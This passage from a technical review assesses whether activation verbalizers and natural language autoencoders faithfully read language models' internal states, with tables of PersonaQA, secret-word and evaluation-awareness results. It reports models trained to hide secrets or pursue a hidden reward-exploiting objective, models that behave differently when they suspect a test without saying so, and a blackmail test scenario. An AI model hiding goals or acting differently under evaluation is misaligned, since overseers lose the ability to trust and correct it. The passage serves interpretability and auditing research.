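| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

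Li and colleagues say that a verbalizer that faithfully translated the activations would have scored zero in the reversed arrangement, but this assumes it could say it had found nothing. LIT trains a model to answer whatever it is asked, Patchscopes gives it a phrase to complete, and neither prompt mentioned declining as an option. A verbalizer that has to answer, and has learned a list of ten possible foods, will be right about 10 percent of the time by guessing. If some foods are more common, it can do better by always naming the most common one.

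The expected score from guessing is much higher for Patchscopes because 32 of its outputs are scored. Between four and five independent guesses among ten answers would produce its average of 0.37, and 32 similar outputs could easily be equivalent to that many independent guesses.

The accuracies therefore don't measure how much the verbalizer remembered about these people. Before its LIT training, it could name the favourite sport of 97 percent of the people it had studied, and the favourite food of 93 percent. If it had read a name from the activations and recalled the facts, sport should have been its best category, but LIT got only 26 percent of the sports right. The 45 percent for food may include some recall. Scoring the same answers against other people's facts would give the missing baseline, which is how often the answers are right by luck.

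The claim that the verbalizer invents answers doesn't depend on any of this. The target had never encountered the fantasy people, so the verbalizer made up every specific answer about their tastes, including the wrong ones. A verbalizer that invented every answer and got them all wrong would score zero, which is the score Li and colleagues expect of a faithful reader. The rate of specific answers, right or wrong, would be more useful than the rate of correct ones.

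Comparing the columns with each other is more informative than comparing either with zero. The average scores were almost the same whether or not the target knew the facts. The comparison is rough because in the first arrangement the verbalizer hadn't studied the people in the test. The samples were also small. With 40 people, an accuracy of 0.25 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.40.

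The same table gives a reason to doubt another of Li and colleagues' conclusions, that verbalizers work only if they share the target's knowledge. They base it on the rise from zero to about 0.24, but the verbalizer hadn't studied those 40 people. It had learned the fantasy vocabulary and the short list of possible answers, which alone would let it score above zero by guessing. A simple classifier trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the activations may have held little information about the answers.

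A further experiment with Patchscopes, using the shuffled facts and the first ten layers, separates the two models' knowledge more cleanly. An ordinary Llama 3 verbalizer was right 1 to 3 percent of the time, whether or not the target had learned the facts. When both models had learned them, accuracy rose to between 19 and 35 percent. The target's knowledge alone therefore didn't improve accuracy. The results table omits the pairing in which only the verbalizer had learned the facts, so it doesn't show whether the verbalizer's knowledge alone was enough.

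### Oracles that recovered facts and secret words

*Activation Oracles* reports more encouraging results from the same kind of test. The researchers trained each oracle only on the original model, so the oracle had no opportunity to learn the facts they later put into a copy of that model.

They built their own version of PersonaQA with guidance from Li and colleagues, whose data wasn't public. It covered 100 people and used only shuffled facts, so that every answer was a word the oracle already knew. Across the open-weight models, an untrained copy of the model given the same activations got about 5 percent of the answers right, and a fully trained oracle got about 14 percent. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 percent.

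Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a given answer, so a blind guess would seldom be right. But the untrained copy is an imperfect measure of guessing, because training could have taught the oracles to answer more briefly, or to choose more popular foods and sports, without making them any better at reading. The missing control is a blank trial in which the trained oracle answers the same questions while reading the original model, which had never learned the facts.

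The targets correctly answered over 80 percent of open questions, such as what Maria Silva's favourite sport was, but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was hockey. On the yes-or-no questions, the oracles for the Llama and Qwen models were more accurate than the targets whose activations they were reading. Apparently the activations can carry a fact that the target fails to use when the question takes an unfamiliar form.

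The evidence from secret words is stronger. The researchers used 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hide a different word. Each target was given a prompt such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The oracle received the target's activations on that prompt and had to name the word. It was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier technique for inspecting a model's internals.

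Guessing can't account for the oracle's 21 percent accuracy. The prompts were the same for all 20 targets, so an oracle that ignored the target's state would give the same mix of answers for each. Any answer could match only one of the 20 words, so that oracle would average at most 5 percent, about a quarter of the actual score. Text inversion can't explain the score either, because the prompt contains no hint of the word.

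In another test, the targets had been trained to assume that the user was a man, or that the user was a woman, and to deny knowing which. The oracle identified the assumed gender 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the last of the three secret-keeping tests, the target's prompt contained a hidden instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text, and the oracle had to say what the instruction was. It succeeded 59 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence because anyone who decoded the prompt could have done the same without seeing the target's activations. Anthropic notes that prompting the target in the right way can also get it to reveal these instructions.

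These scores depend on choices an auditor would find hard to make. The researchers wrote two questions for each task and kept whichever worked better on a separate set of prompts. Which activations the oracles received mattered even more. Oracles trained only to answer questions about a target's hidden instructions improved from 4.4 to 21.6 percent on the secret words when they received just the activation at the point where the target's reply begins. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which activations work best.

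### Why the two sets of results differ

The papers' results on the test they share are closer than their conclusions suggest. On the shuffled facts, LIT averaged about 4 percent and the open-weight oracles about 14 percent, both far below what the targets could answer when asked directly. The conclusions, "zero" and "recovers fine-tuned knowledge," differ largely because Li and colleagues emphasize the fantasy facts, which the oracle researchers never tried, while the oracle researchers emphasize secrets.

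Training probably explains part of the remaining gap. LIT was trained only on questions about hidden instructions, which made up a small part of the oracles' training. A Qwen3-8B oracle trained on those questions alone did poorly on both invented people and secret words, much as LIT had, and adding the other material improved it a lot. But with Claude Haiku 3.5, the differences between training sets were within the margin of error, so broader training can't be the whole explanation.

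The choice of layers may also matter. Li and colleagues averaged their scores over activations from layers 1 to 15 of a 32-layer model, while the oracles read from halfway up. This makes little difference for a fact stated in the prompt, because early layers already contain the words. But the target may need several layers after reading the name to retrieve a fact stored in its weights. If so, the average includes many layers where the target had not yet retrieved the fact.

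The target's task when the researcher takes its activations probably matters more. A model that has just been told to reveal a secret word is very likely to represent that word. But nothing in the sentence "My name is Maria Silva" calls for her favourite board game, let alone all six of her attributes, so a model reading it may not represent them. This would explain why the same oracles do well on secrets and poorly on invented people, and it fits the classifier's low scores in PersonaQA. Researchers could test this explanation by having the target read a sentence that does call for the fact, such as one about Silva sitting down to play her favourite game.

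The explainer's own expectations also differ between the tests. A name like Mohammad Aziz suggests a country, and that expectation competes with whatever the activations contain. Nothing about "What is the word?" suggests "moon", so even a faint trace of the word in the activations can decide the answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* concludes that the oracle's own knowledge also dominated on the topics censored in Chinese models.

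If this is right, an explainer is least trustworthy where its answers sound most natural. It would help to know which wrong answers the oracles gave about the shuffled facts. If they gave Ahmed Hassan's country as Egypt when the target had learned it was Italy, they were filling gaps in the same way as LIT. If their wrong answers were unrelated to the names, they were guessing, and an auditor could catch many of those errors by asking several times. Their answers carry no warning in either case. The oracle researchers acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

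### When an oracle detects a word but doesn't say it

An explainer can also fail without being misled by its own knowledge. Bersia and Gaintseva tested whether training an oracle on a secret-keeping model's activations would make it better at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). Some copies gave hints, and others learned to refuse. The researchers then compared an oracle trained on the original model with oracles trained on the fine-tuned copies.

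The researchers took activations from the targets' replies in five situations. In three, the user asked for a hint, tried to trick the target into revealing the word, or told it to picture the word silently. The other two were controls. In one, the researchers replaced the target's reply to a hint request with a fixed neutral phrase, such as "I understand." In the other, they asked an unrelated question, such as "What is 15 times 27?"

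The paper presents the scores of 94, 71 and 35 percent mentioned earlier as averages over all the situations, but its detailed results give these averages only for hints. The next table shows the average over the five words in each situation, for targets trained only on the game and willing to give hints.

| What the target was doing | Oracle trained on original model | Oracles trained on other words | Oracles trained on the same word |
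|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Picturing the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Responding to a trick | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | 0% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hints are the easiest case and the least informative about privileged information. If the target has just written that its word grows on trees and turns red in autumn, an oracle could recover that text and work out the word from it. The fixed replies rule this out, because every target processes the same words. As with the Gemma models, ignoring the target's state would limit an oracle's score, here to an average of 20 percent over five words. The original-model oracle got 68 percent, so it was clearly reporting something that wasn't in the text.

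Even this oracle did much worse with targets that had learned to refuse. It named their words 44 percent of the time when the user asked for a hint, and about 2 percent of the time when the target gave a fixed reply. It may succeed with the cooperative targets because they tend to prepare hints, which keeps the word active even when they reply only "I understand."

The unrelated questions check for lucky guessing. An oracle that tended to say "moon" whenever it was asked for a secret word would have scored on the target hiding "moon", but every oracle scored zero. This doesn't mean that the oracles correctly reported finding no word. The researchers always asked them "What is the secret word in this text?", which presupposes that there is one, and exact matching scores a wrong word the same as a refusal.

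Training on secret-keepers seems to have harmed the oracles in two different ways. With hints, oracles trained on any secret word did worse, and those trained on the word they now had to find did much worse. With the fixed replies, they nearly always failed whichever word they had trained on, so that harm was mostly general. Mixing ordinary conversations into the targets' training reduced both effects. When half of the material was ordinary, oracles trained on no secret word, a different word and the word they had to find scored 78, 73 and 66 percent on hints, and 84, 33 and 15 percent on the fixed replies.

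A target that was hiding both "leaf" and "moon" provides a check on whether the blind spot belongs to the target or the oracle. After a hint, an oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a probability of 0.011, and one trained on "moon" gave it 0.069. The "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a probability of 0.239, and the "moon" oracle gave it 0.143. Both oracles read the same activations, but each gave the word it had trained on a lower probability than the other oracle did, which suggests that the blind spot belongs to the oracle.

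The hidden word reached the oracle, and a classifier could still detect it inside, but the oracle didn't output it. This differs from the invention in the PersonaQA results, where the verbalizer supplied content that the target hadn't provided. Bersia and Gaintseva traced part of the cause to the oracle's middle layers. When they removed the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23, out of 36, the probability of the hidden word rose to between 1.5 and 3 times its previous value. For most words, it was still well below the level that the original-model oracle reached.

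However, the two errors can look identical to someone reading the answers. An oracle that fails to name the secret word usually names another one, often confidently. When the "moon" oracle read fixed replies from the "moon" target, it gave its first choice an average probability of 0.85, and "moon" almost none. An auditor would therefore not detect the problem from the oracle's confidence. Some of the substitutes are close in meaning to the secret word, and using a judge that accepted near neighbours, such as "banner" for "flag", raised the same-word score from 35 to 51 percent. Others are unrelated to the secret word.

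Auditors should train the oracle on a version of the target from before it acquired whatever they are looking for, as the oracle researchers did. That is easy when researchers plant the secret themselves. But if a model picks up an unwanted goal during its original training, there may be no earlier version that is both capable enough to use and free of the goal. An oracle trained on the finished model could then learn to treat the goal as background. Researchers have shown this effect only in the word game, with one model and five words.

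### An explainer that starts out knowing the answer

The practice audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has the opposite weakness. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights already held the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring system. When it named the fictitious Oxford study, it could have read the name from the activations, or it could have picked up something less specific from them and filled in the name from its own weights.

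This makes the audit a matched trial. It shows that an auditor with this tool can discover the hidden objective, but it doesn't test whether the tool would work if only the target had that objective. The difference would matter if the developer retrained the model to remove the objective but kept using the old verbalizer. A verbalizer that reported what was in the target would then stop mentioning the flaws, while one that invented its explanations might go on describing the removed objective.

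A blank trial would be the easiest way to find out. The researchers could run the same conversations through an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that had never seen the documents, give its activations to the same verbalizer, and count how often the descriptions mentioned the scoring system or the Oxford study. They could also train another verbalizer from the ordinary model and have it read the altered model's activations. If it still described the hidden objective, that information couldn't have come from the verbalizer's own weights.

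The second design might make the descriptions worse, since a verbalizer probably reads activations best when they come from a model very similar to itself. When Li and colleagues paired models from different companies, the verbalizer could hardly read anything. But an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and its altered copy would differ far less, and the secret-word tests show that an oracle trained on an original model can read fine-tuned versions of it.

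The oracle researchers also tried this arrangement on more worrying hidden training. They fine-tuned six models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement for dangerous sports, mixing in ordinary conversations so that the models behaved normally on most subjects. They then gave each model a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and asked the oracle what was happening in the text. Because both models received the same request, the subtraction removed much of what came from the words, and the oracle was unlikely to bring up investments or medicine on its own.

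An AI agent received ten of the oracle's descriptions, could question both models, and then guessed what the training had been. It averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the general subject, such as finance, without saying that the advice was bad. An earlier method for interpreting the same differences did equally well, and agents that could only question the models did slightly worse. Most of the six models no longer showed any broader misbehaviour, so a higher score may not have been possible.

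## Tests that change the target's state and watch the report

Training a fact into one model but not the other takes time, and the fact still may not be active when the target processes the test sentence. Altering the target's activations directly avoids both problems. The target processes the same text twice with the same weights, and the researcher adds something to its activations the second time. If the explainer's account consistently changes to match, the new content came from the target's state, because the text, the question and the explainer were the same both times.

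Researchers call this steering. They build a list of numbers, known as a steering vector, that stands for a concept, and add a multiple of it to the target's activation:

h → h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the vector and α sets the strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computes v by giving the model "Tell me about" followed by a word, taking the activation at the last token, and subtracting the average activation for 100 unrelated words. This leaves roughly the part of the activation that is specific to the word's concept. On average, the vectors made this way for 500 concepts had almost nothing in common.

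Changing the prompt also changes the target's state, but an explainer that can see or recover the new text can guess what happened. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that adds one factor to a prompt, then checks whether the model's decision changes and whether its explanation mentions the factor. The explanation counts as faithful if it mentions a factor that changed the decision or omits one that didn't. Suppose the added factor is a note that a professor prefers answer B, and the model switches to B and cites the professor. The explanation is probably right, but anyone who had read the prompt and the answer could have given it. The test can catch explanations that omit a real influence, but it can't show where correct explanations came from.

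### Naming a concept that researchers added

Bazzani and Mossing used steering to test NLAs for Qwen3-8B. They built vectors for 58 concepts and added them at layer 12 while the model read 48 unrelated web documents. After the model finished processing each document, the NLA described the resulting activations, and a judge decided whether the description was noticeably about the added concept. They left out xylophones because that vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones, so a failure to mention them would have been weak evidence against the NLA.

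Nothing in the documents called for a mention of the concept. Although the NLA was trained only on layer 24, it named the concepts more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24. So if a description of one layer omits a concept, the target may still represent that concept at another layer.

The NLA also became less sensitive to the added concepts after brief training against false claims about the text, possibly because those concepts are, by design, missing from the text. An NLA that learns to stick to the text may also learn to leave out whatever is only in the target's state, which is what an auditor most wants to know.

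*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tests verbalizers on activations that no text had produced. The researchers made these activations by word arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give something close to "queen", and tried 30,176 such combinations on NLAs for four models. With activations taken at the words themselves, 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions named the expected answer. The descriptions often mentioned the two added words but almost never the subtracted one, even though it was closely related to one of the others.

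The verbalizer might have produced "queen" from "woman" alone, by word association. To check, the researchers kept only the analogies in which the word in the role of "woman" never led to the answer on its own. The combined activation still produced the answer in 77 to 82 percent of descriptions, so the answer depended on the combination. However, the verbalizer may have done the last step itself, by detecting something royal and something female and supplying the word "queen".

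### Swapping states while the candidates stay fixed

Concept Lens, the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), first lists candidate concepts using the prompt and some hints from the activation. It then ranks them by how closely each one's own representation matches the activation. In one example, the target is prompted for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", it presumably has to represent the concept of a black hole.

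The list can be pure guesswork, since anyone who reads the prompt might suggest "black hole". To test the ranking, the researchers kept the list fixed and swapped in an activation from a paired prompt about a different concept. The ranking shifted towards the other concept, so it didn't depend on the list alone. Text inversion could still explain the shift, because the new activation carried traces of the other prompt's words as well as whatever the target had inferred from them.

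In another experiment, the researchers left the prompt unchanged but replaced the representation of one concept in the target's activations with that of its partner, then checked the target's ten most likely answers. In 16 to 59 percent of trials, depending on the model and the version of the method, the top ten included the partner's answer but not the original one. Adding the partner's representation without removing the original had this effect in 7 to 55 percent of trials, and adding a random vector of the same size did so in less than 2 percent. So the representations that Concept Lens uses for its ranking also affect how the target computes its answer.

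### Measuring whether a model thinks it is being tested

In these experiments the researchers knew which concept they had added. Auditors want to use verbalizers for questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and it may not mention its suspicion. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add a certain kind of label to their code more often during tests. After the researchers removed every detectable mention of testing from the reasoning, the difference in how often the models added the label during tests and otherwise was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

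Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one run, it didn't blackmail him and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Because nobody can observe what the model believed, the researchers changed conditions that should make it more or less likely to believe it was being tested, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly.

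They took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, and a grading model read the NLA's description of each one. One description that referred to being tested was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97 percent.

They first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The NLA flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of the evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, the NLA flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 13 percent, so a rate just above 5 percent on an evaluation isn't clearly higher than the rate in ordinary use. Some of the gaps are much wider. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But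 Doesn't Say*, the rate was 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1 percent on real conversations with Claude.

The evaluation transcripts contain different text from the ordinary ones, so the difference in measured awareness could come from the verbalizer. One description that counted as awareness on SWE-bench was "Consistent with swebench task format". The verbalizer is a version of Claude and may have learned what the benchmark looks like. It could detect a bug report about popular software and recognise the benchmark even if the target had not. A useful control would be to give a copy of the verbalizer the same text without activations and count how often it mentions a test.

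The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The rate of flagged transcripts stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several of the falls were within the margin of error. Again, the rewriting removed cues that both the verbalizer and the target could have used. It may also have missed some cues that mattered to the target. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in several open models depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. The awareness disappeared when instructions to reflect on their own thinking were removed from the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left the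 system prompts unchanged.

Steering comes closest to an authorship test because it changes the target's state. The researchers subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a matched prompt that said the model was being tested. They then added or subtracted a small multiple of the difference while Opus 4.6 worked through six evaluations. On all six, adding it raised the rate of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the rate. This happened even on exam questions where the model never mentioned being tested.

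However, the steered model wrote new responses, so the text at the tokens the NLA described could have changed along with the state. Having the model reread one fixed response with and without steering would prevent this. The researchers also added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have detected the idea of testing in the vector itself, as it detects other added concepts, without the target suspecting anything.

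Other work suggests that steering of this kind does affect the target. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026) used it to make a model that behaved differently in tests act as it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering open models towards "evaluation" made them more likely to mention being tested, although the effect varied between models and strong steering sometimes made one of them return empty responses. These experiments don't show whether an NLA would be describing the target's response to the vector or the vector itself.

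Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. All three changes would have the same effect on a state that merely represented an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark. The experiments therefore show that something in the target tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that it is a belief about being tested. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know which evaluations look most artificial to the model, but the claim that Claude knew it was being tested needs more evidence.

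Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that their measure moves in the same direction as the model's suspicion that it is being tested. They say it isn't calibrated, so a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time. The rule flags a transcript if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. This threshold is arbitrary, and it has a large effect on the rate. If each NLA description had an independent chance of one in a thousand of mentioning a test, the rule would flag about 5 percent of transcripts. At one in a hundred, it would flag 39 percent.

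The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, the model openly said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. The researchers attribute this to sampling only 50 tokens from very long responses. But even the descriptions for tokens right next to the model's statement didn't mention suspicion.

### A model that marks when it recognises a test

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model whose suspicions of being evaluated can be checked. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models called X100, which print the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to leave the symbol and any talk of evaluation out of its reasoning. Finally, they told the model that it was an X100 model and counted how often § appeared in its answers.

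The table shows the percentage of answers with the symbol for three of the sets of prompts they used.

| Prompts | No change | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

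The symbol clearly responds to what the model is told about its situation and, less strongly, to steering. Without either, it mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. It appeared more often on prompts that the original Qwen had said looked like test questions, but not on prompts where Qwen had suspected that someone was testing its behaviour.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations computed before it appeared. Activation oracles did poorly, and their best combination of question and layer had a median AUROC of only 0.632 over four sets of prompts (chance is 0.5). The original model, without oracle training, reached 0.580 with its own best combination, so the training had added little. The best of the other methods, which estimates what words an activation makes the model likely to produce later, reached 0.717.

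They did not test NLAs, but this model would be a good way to interpret the steering result for Opus 4.6. On the harmful requests, the same steering vector produced the symbol on some prompts and not on others. An NLA that only recognised the vector would mention testing equally often in both groups. If the NLA mentioned testing more often on the prompts where the symbol later appeared, it would be picking up something about how the target had responded.

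### Editing the explanation and feeding it back

Because an NLA's reconstructor turns text back into an activation, researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, by editing the explanation and seeing whether the target's behaviour follows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, in which someone sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break before it already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor produced one activation from the original description and another from the edited one. They called the difference Δ and added it to the target's activation at the line break:

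h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so α is the size of the change relative to the activation. Once α reached 0.5, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read a layer that earlier researchers had linked to planning the rhyme.

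The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. The researchers' other edit avoids this problem. A scoring rule in the system prompt rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting vector at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers depends on the size of the reward in the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

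They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the vector might instead act like an extra instruction saying that even numbers are penalised. An even simpler explanation is that the vector may just have weakened the model's representation of the reward. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when the prompt didn't mention a reward, so any vector with that effect would produce more odd numbers, whether or not it conveyed a penalty. A random vector doesn't control for this, but deleting "reward" from the description without replacing it with "penalty" would.

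Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, edited the NLA's descriptions in opposite directions, which makes the result easier to interpret. The target was a small Qwen3 model that often interrupts its reasoning with words like "Wait". At points where it was going to continue normally, it started the next paragraph with doubt 8.8 percent of the time. Editing the description to predict doubt raised this to 35.1 percent, while editing it to predict that the model would carry on gave 6.5 percent, as did a random vector. At points where the model was about to write "Wait", the edit to carry on reduced doubt from 96.5 to 74.2 percent, while a random vector reduced it only to 94.1 percent. The edit predicting doubt made almost no difference there.

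These results show that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that the target acts on. They are weaker evidence about the verbalizer, since a researcher could write both descriptions by hand without looking at an activation. Vitenko acknowledges not having tested whether the NLA's own description was needed. The reconstructor also seems able to work well without true descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA that rebuilt activations almost as accurately as others, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. In the couplet, a verbalizer that had picked up "carrot" and "grab it" could easily have guessed the rabbit.

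### Authored details in a reported account

The description that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited also mentioned a header reading "Foolish poetry!" and quoted a line about wearing a white jacket. Neither was in the prompt, and the edit left both unchanged. Even if the NLA read the rabbit from the target's activations, the experiment gives no reason to believe the rest of the description. Similarly, one of Vitenko's descriptions correctly stated that the target had just found a contradiction in its working, but supported this by quoting a sentence that the target had never written.

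Some invented details are harder to spot because they change whenever the target's state does. Suppose a researcher adds the concept of volcanoes to a target's activations, and the NLA describes a school report about Vesuvius. Without the added concept, the volcano and Vesuvius both disappear from the description. The activations may have contained only the general idea of a volcano, and the NLA may have added Vesuvius as a famous example, but comparing the two descriptions would suggest that it had reported both. The Finnish facilitators did something similar when they saw the word "sleeps" and typed that a girl was sleeping in bed. A different word would have led them to type a different scene, even though they had invented the girl themselves.

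The measure of reporting used earlier can separate the two. Let R₁ be the theme of the account and R₂ the detail. Then

I(R₁,R₂;T|S) = I(R₁;T|S) + I(R₂;T|R₁,S)

The left side is above zero whenever the theme depends on the target's state. The last term is above zero only if the detail gives information about the state beyond what the theme gives. To test for this, a researcher has to keep the theme the same and vary the detail, for example by adding Vesuvius to the target's state on some trials and Etna on others. If the NLA outputs "Vesuvius" equally often on both, the name is coming from the NLA and not from the target's state.

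The same approach could help with evaluation awareness, where the theme is that a prompt looks like a test and the detail is that the target believes it is being tested. The model that prints § did so in 99.7 percent of its answers to exam questions, but in only 0.1 percent when an added sentence said the questions weren't an evaluation. The questions still looked like an exam, so an NLA that kept describing the model as aware of being evaluated would be inferring the belief from the format. If the NLA stopped describing it that way, the result would be harder to interpret, because the NLA could have picked up the added sentence from the activations.

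## Tests that rebuild the activation from the explanation

Researchers need a separate experiment to find out whether an NLA reports Vesuvius or adds it, and they can only test details they have planted. They can also check an NLA automatically, using the same test they train it with. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have contained something about the activation. Anthropic scores an NLA by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, according to *Natural language autoencoders*, its public announcement of the method. Researchers can compute this score without knowing what the target model's activation represents, so it would be useful if a high score also meant that the descriptions were true.

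### How the verbalizer and reconstructor learn

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. A researcher takes an activation h from one layer of the target, usually past the middle, and scales it to a fixed length. The researcher then puts it into the verbalizer's prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a description, z. The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z inside a short prompt, and a simple learned formula converts its activation at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of h.

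Untrained copies can't do this because the verbalizer has never encountered an activation from that depth in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would use there to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Claude had the text but not the activation, so each summary is a guess about what the target was computing.

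After the warm start, the two models train without summaries. The verbalizer describes each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kinds of descriptions that lead to good rebuilds. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. Both are trying to reduce the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English. The warm start makes them readable, and a penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start style helps keep them that way. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as the rebuilds improved.

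Researchers usually convert the error into the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If outputting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. An NLA typically reaches an FVE between 0.3 and 0.4 after the warm start, and the finished Claude NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

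### What a good rebuild proves

If a description would be the same whatever the target's state, it can't help the reconstructor. A high FVE on new activations therefore shows that the descriptions depend on the target, as the definition of reporting requires.

Training even removes text that doesn't depend on the target. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which every warm-start summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to end all its descriptions this way, but dropped the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. The descriptions had a length limit, so the sentence presumably took up room that the verbalizer could use for something informative.

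The score applies to the description as a whole, so two useful claims out of ten might be enough for a good rebuild. Those claims need not be true. If an explainer always swaps "leaf" and "moon", a reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap and rebuild the activations as well as if every answer had been right.

Much of an activation can be predicted from the last few words of the text, so a good rebuild isn't evidence of privileged information either. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA they gave 12 activations at once scored about 0.8, but its descriptions copied, on average, a run of 11 tokens from the text. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a 2026 forum post, cites a more direct no-access baseline, in which a language model wrote descriptions from the text without ever receiving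 the activation. Rebuilds from these descriptions were about as good as those from a real verbalizer's.

The NLA mentioned earlier, 99.3 percent of whose statements were implausible, shows that an activation can be rebuilt from an explanation with very little truth in it. For its warm start, the researchers asked Claude to write false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. At the end of the warm start, this NLA had an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on ordinary summaries. After reinforcement learning, the first NLA reached 0.68 and the ordinary one 0.70. Over the same training, the share of plausible claims rose only from 0.08 to 0.7 percent in the first NLA's descriptions and fell from 21 to 7.6 percent in the ordinary one's.

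The researchers suggest two reasons why the activation can be rebuilt so well from false descriptions. Even when told to make everything up, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67, so that word may supply most of the information the reconstructor uses. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode.

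### Themes, details and deleted claims

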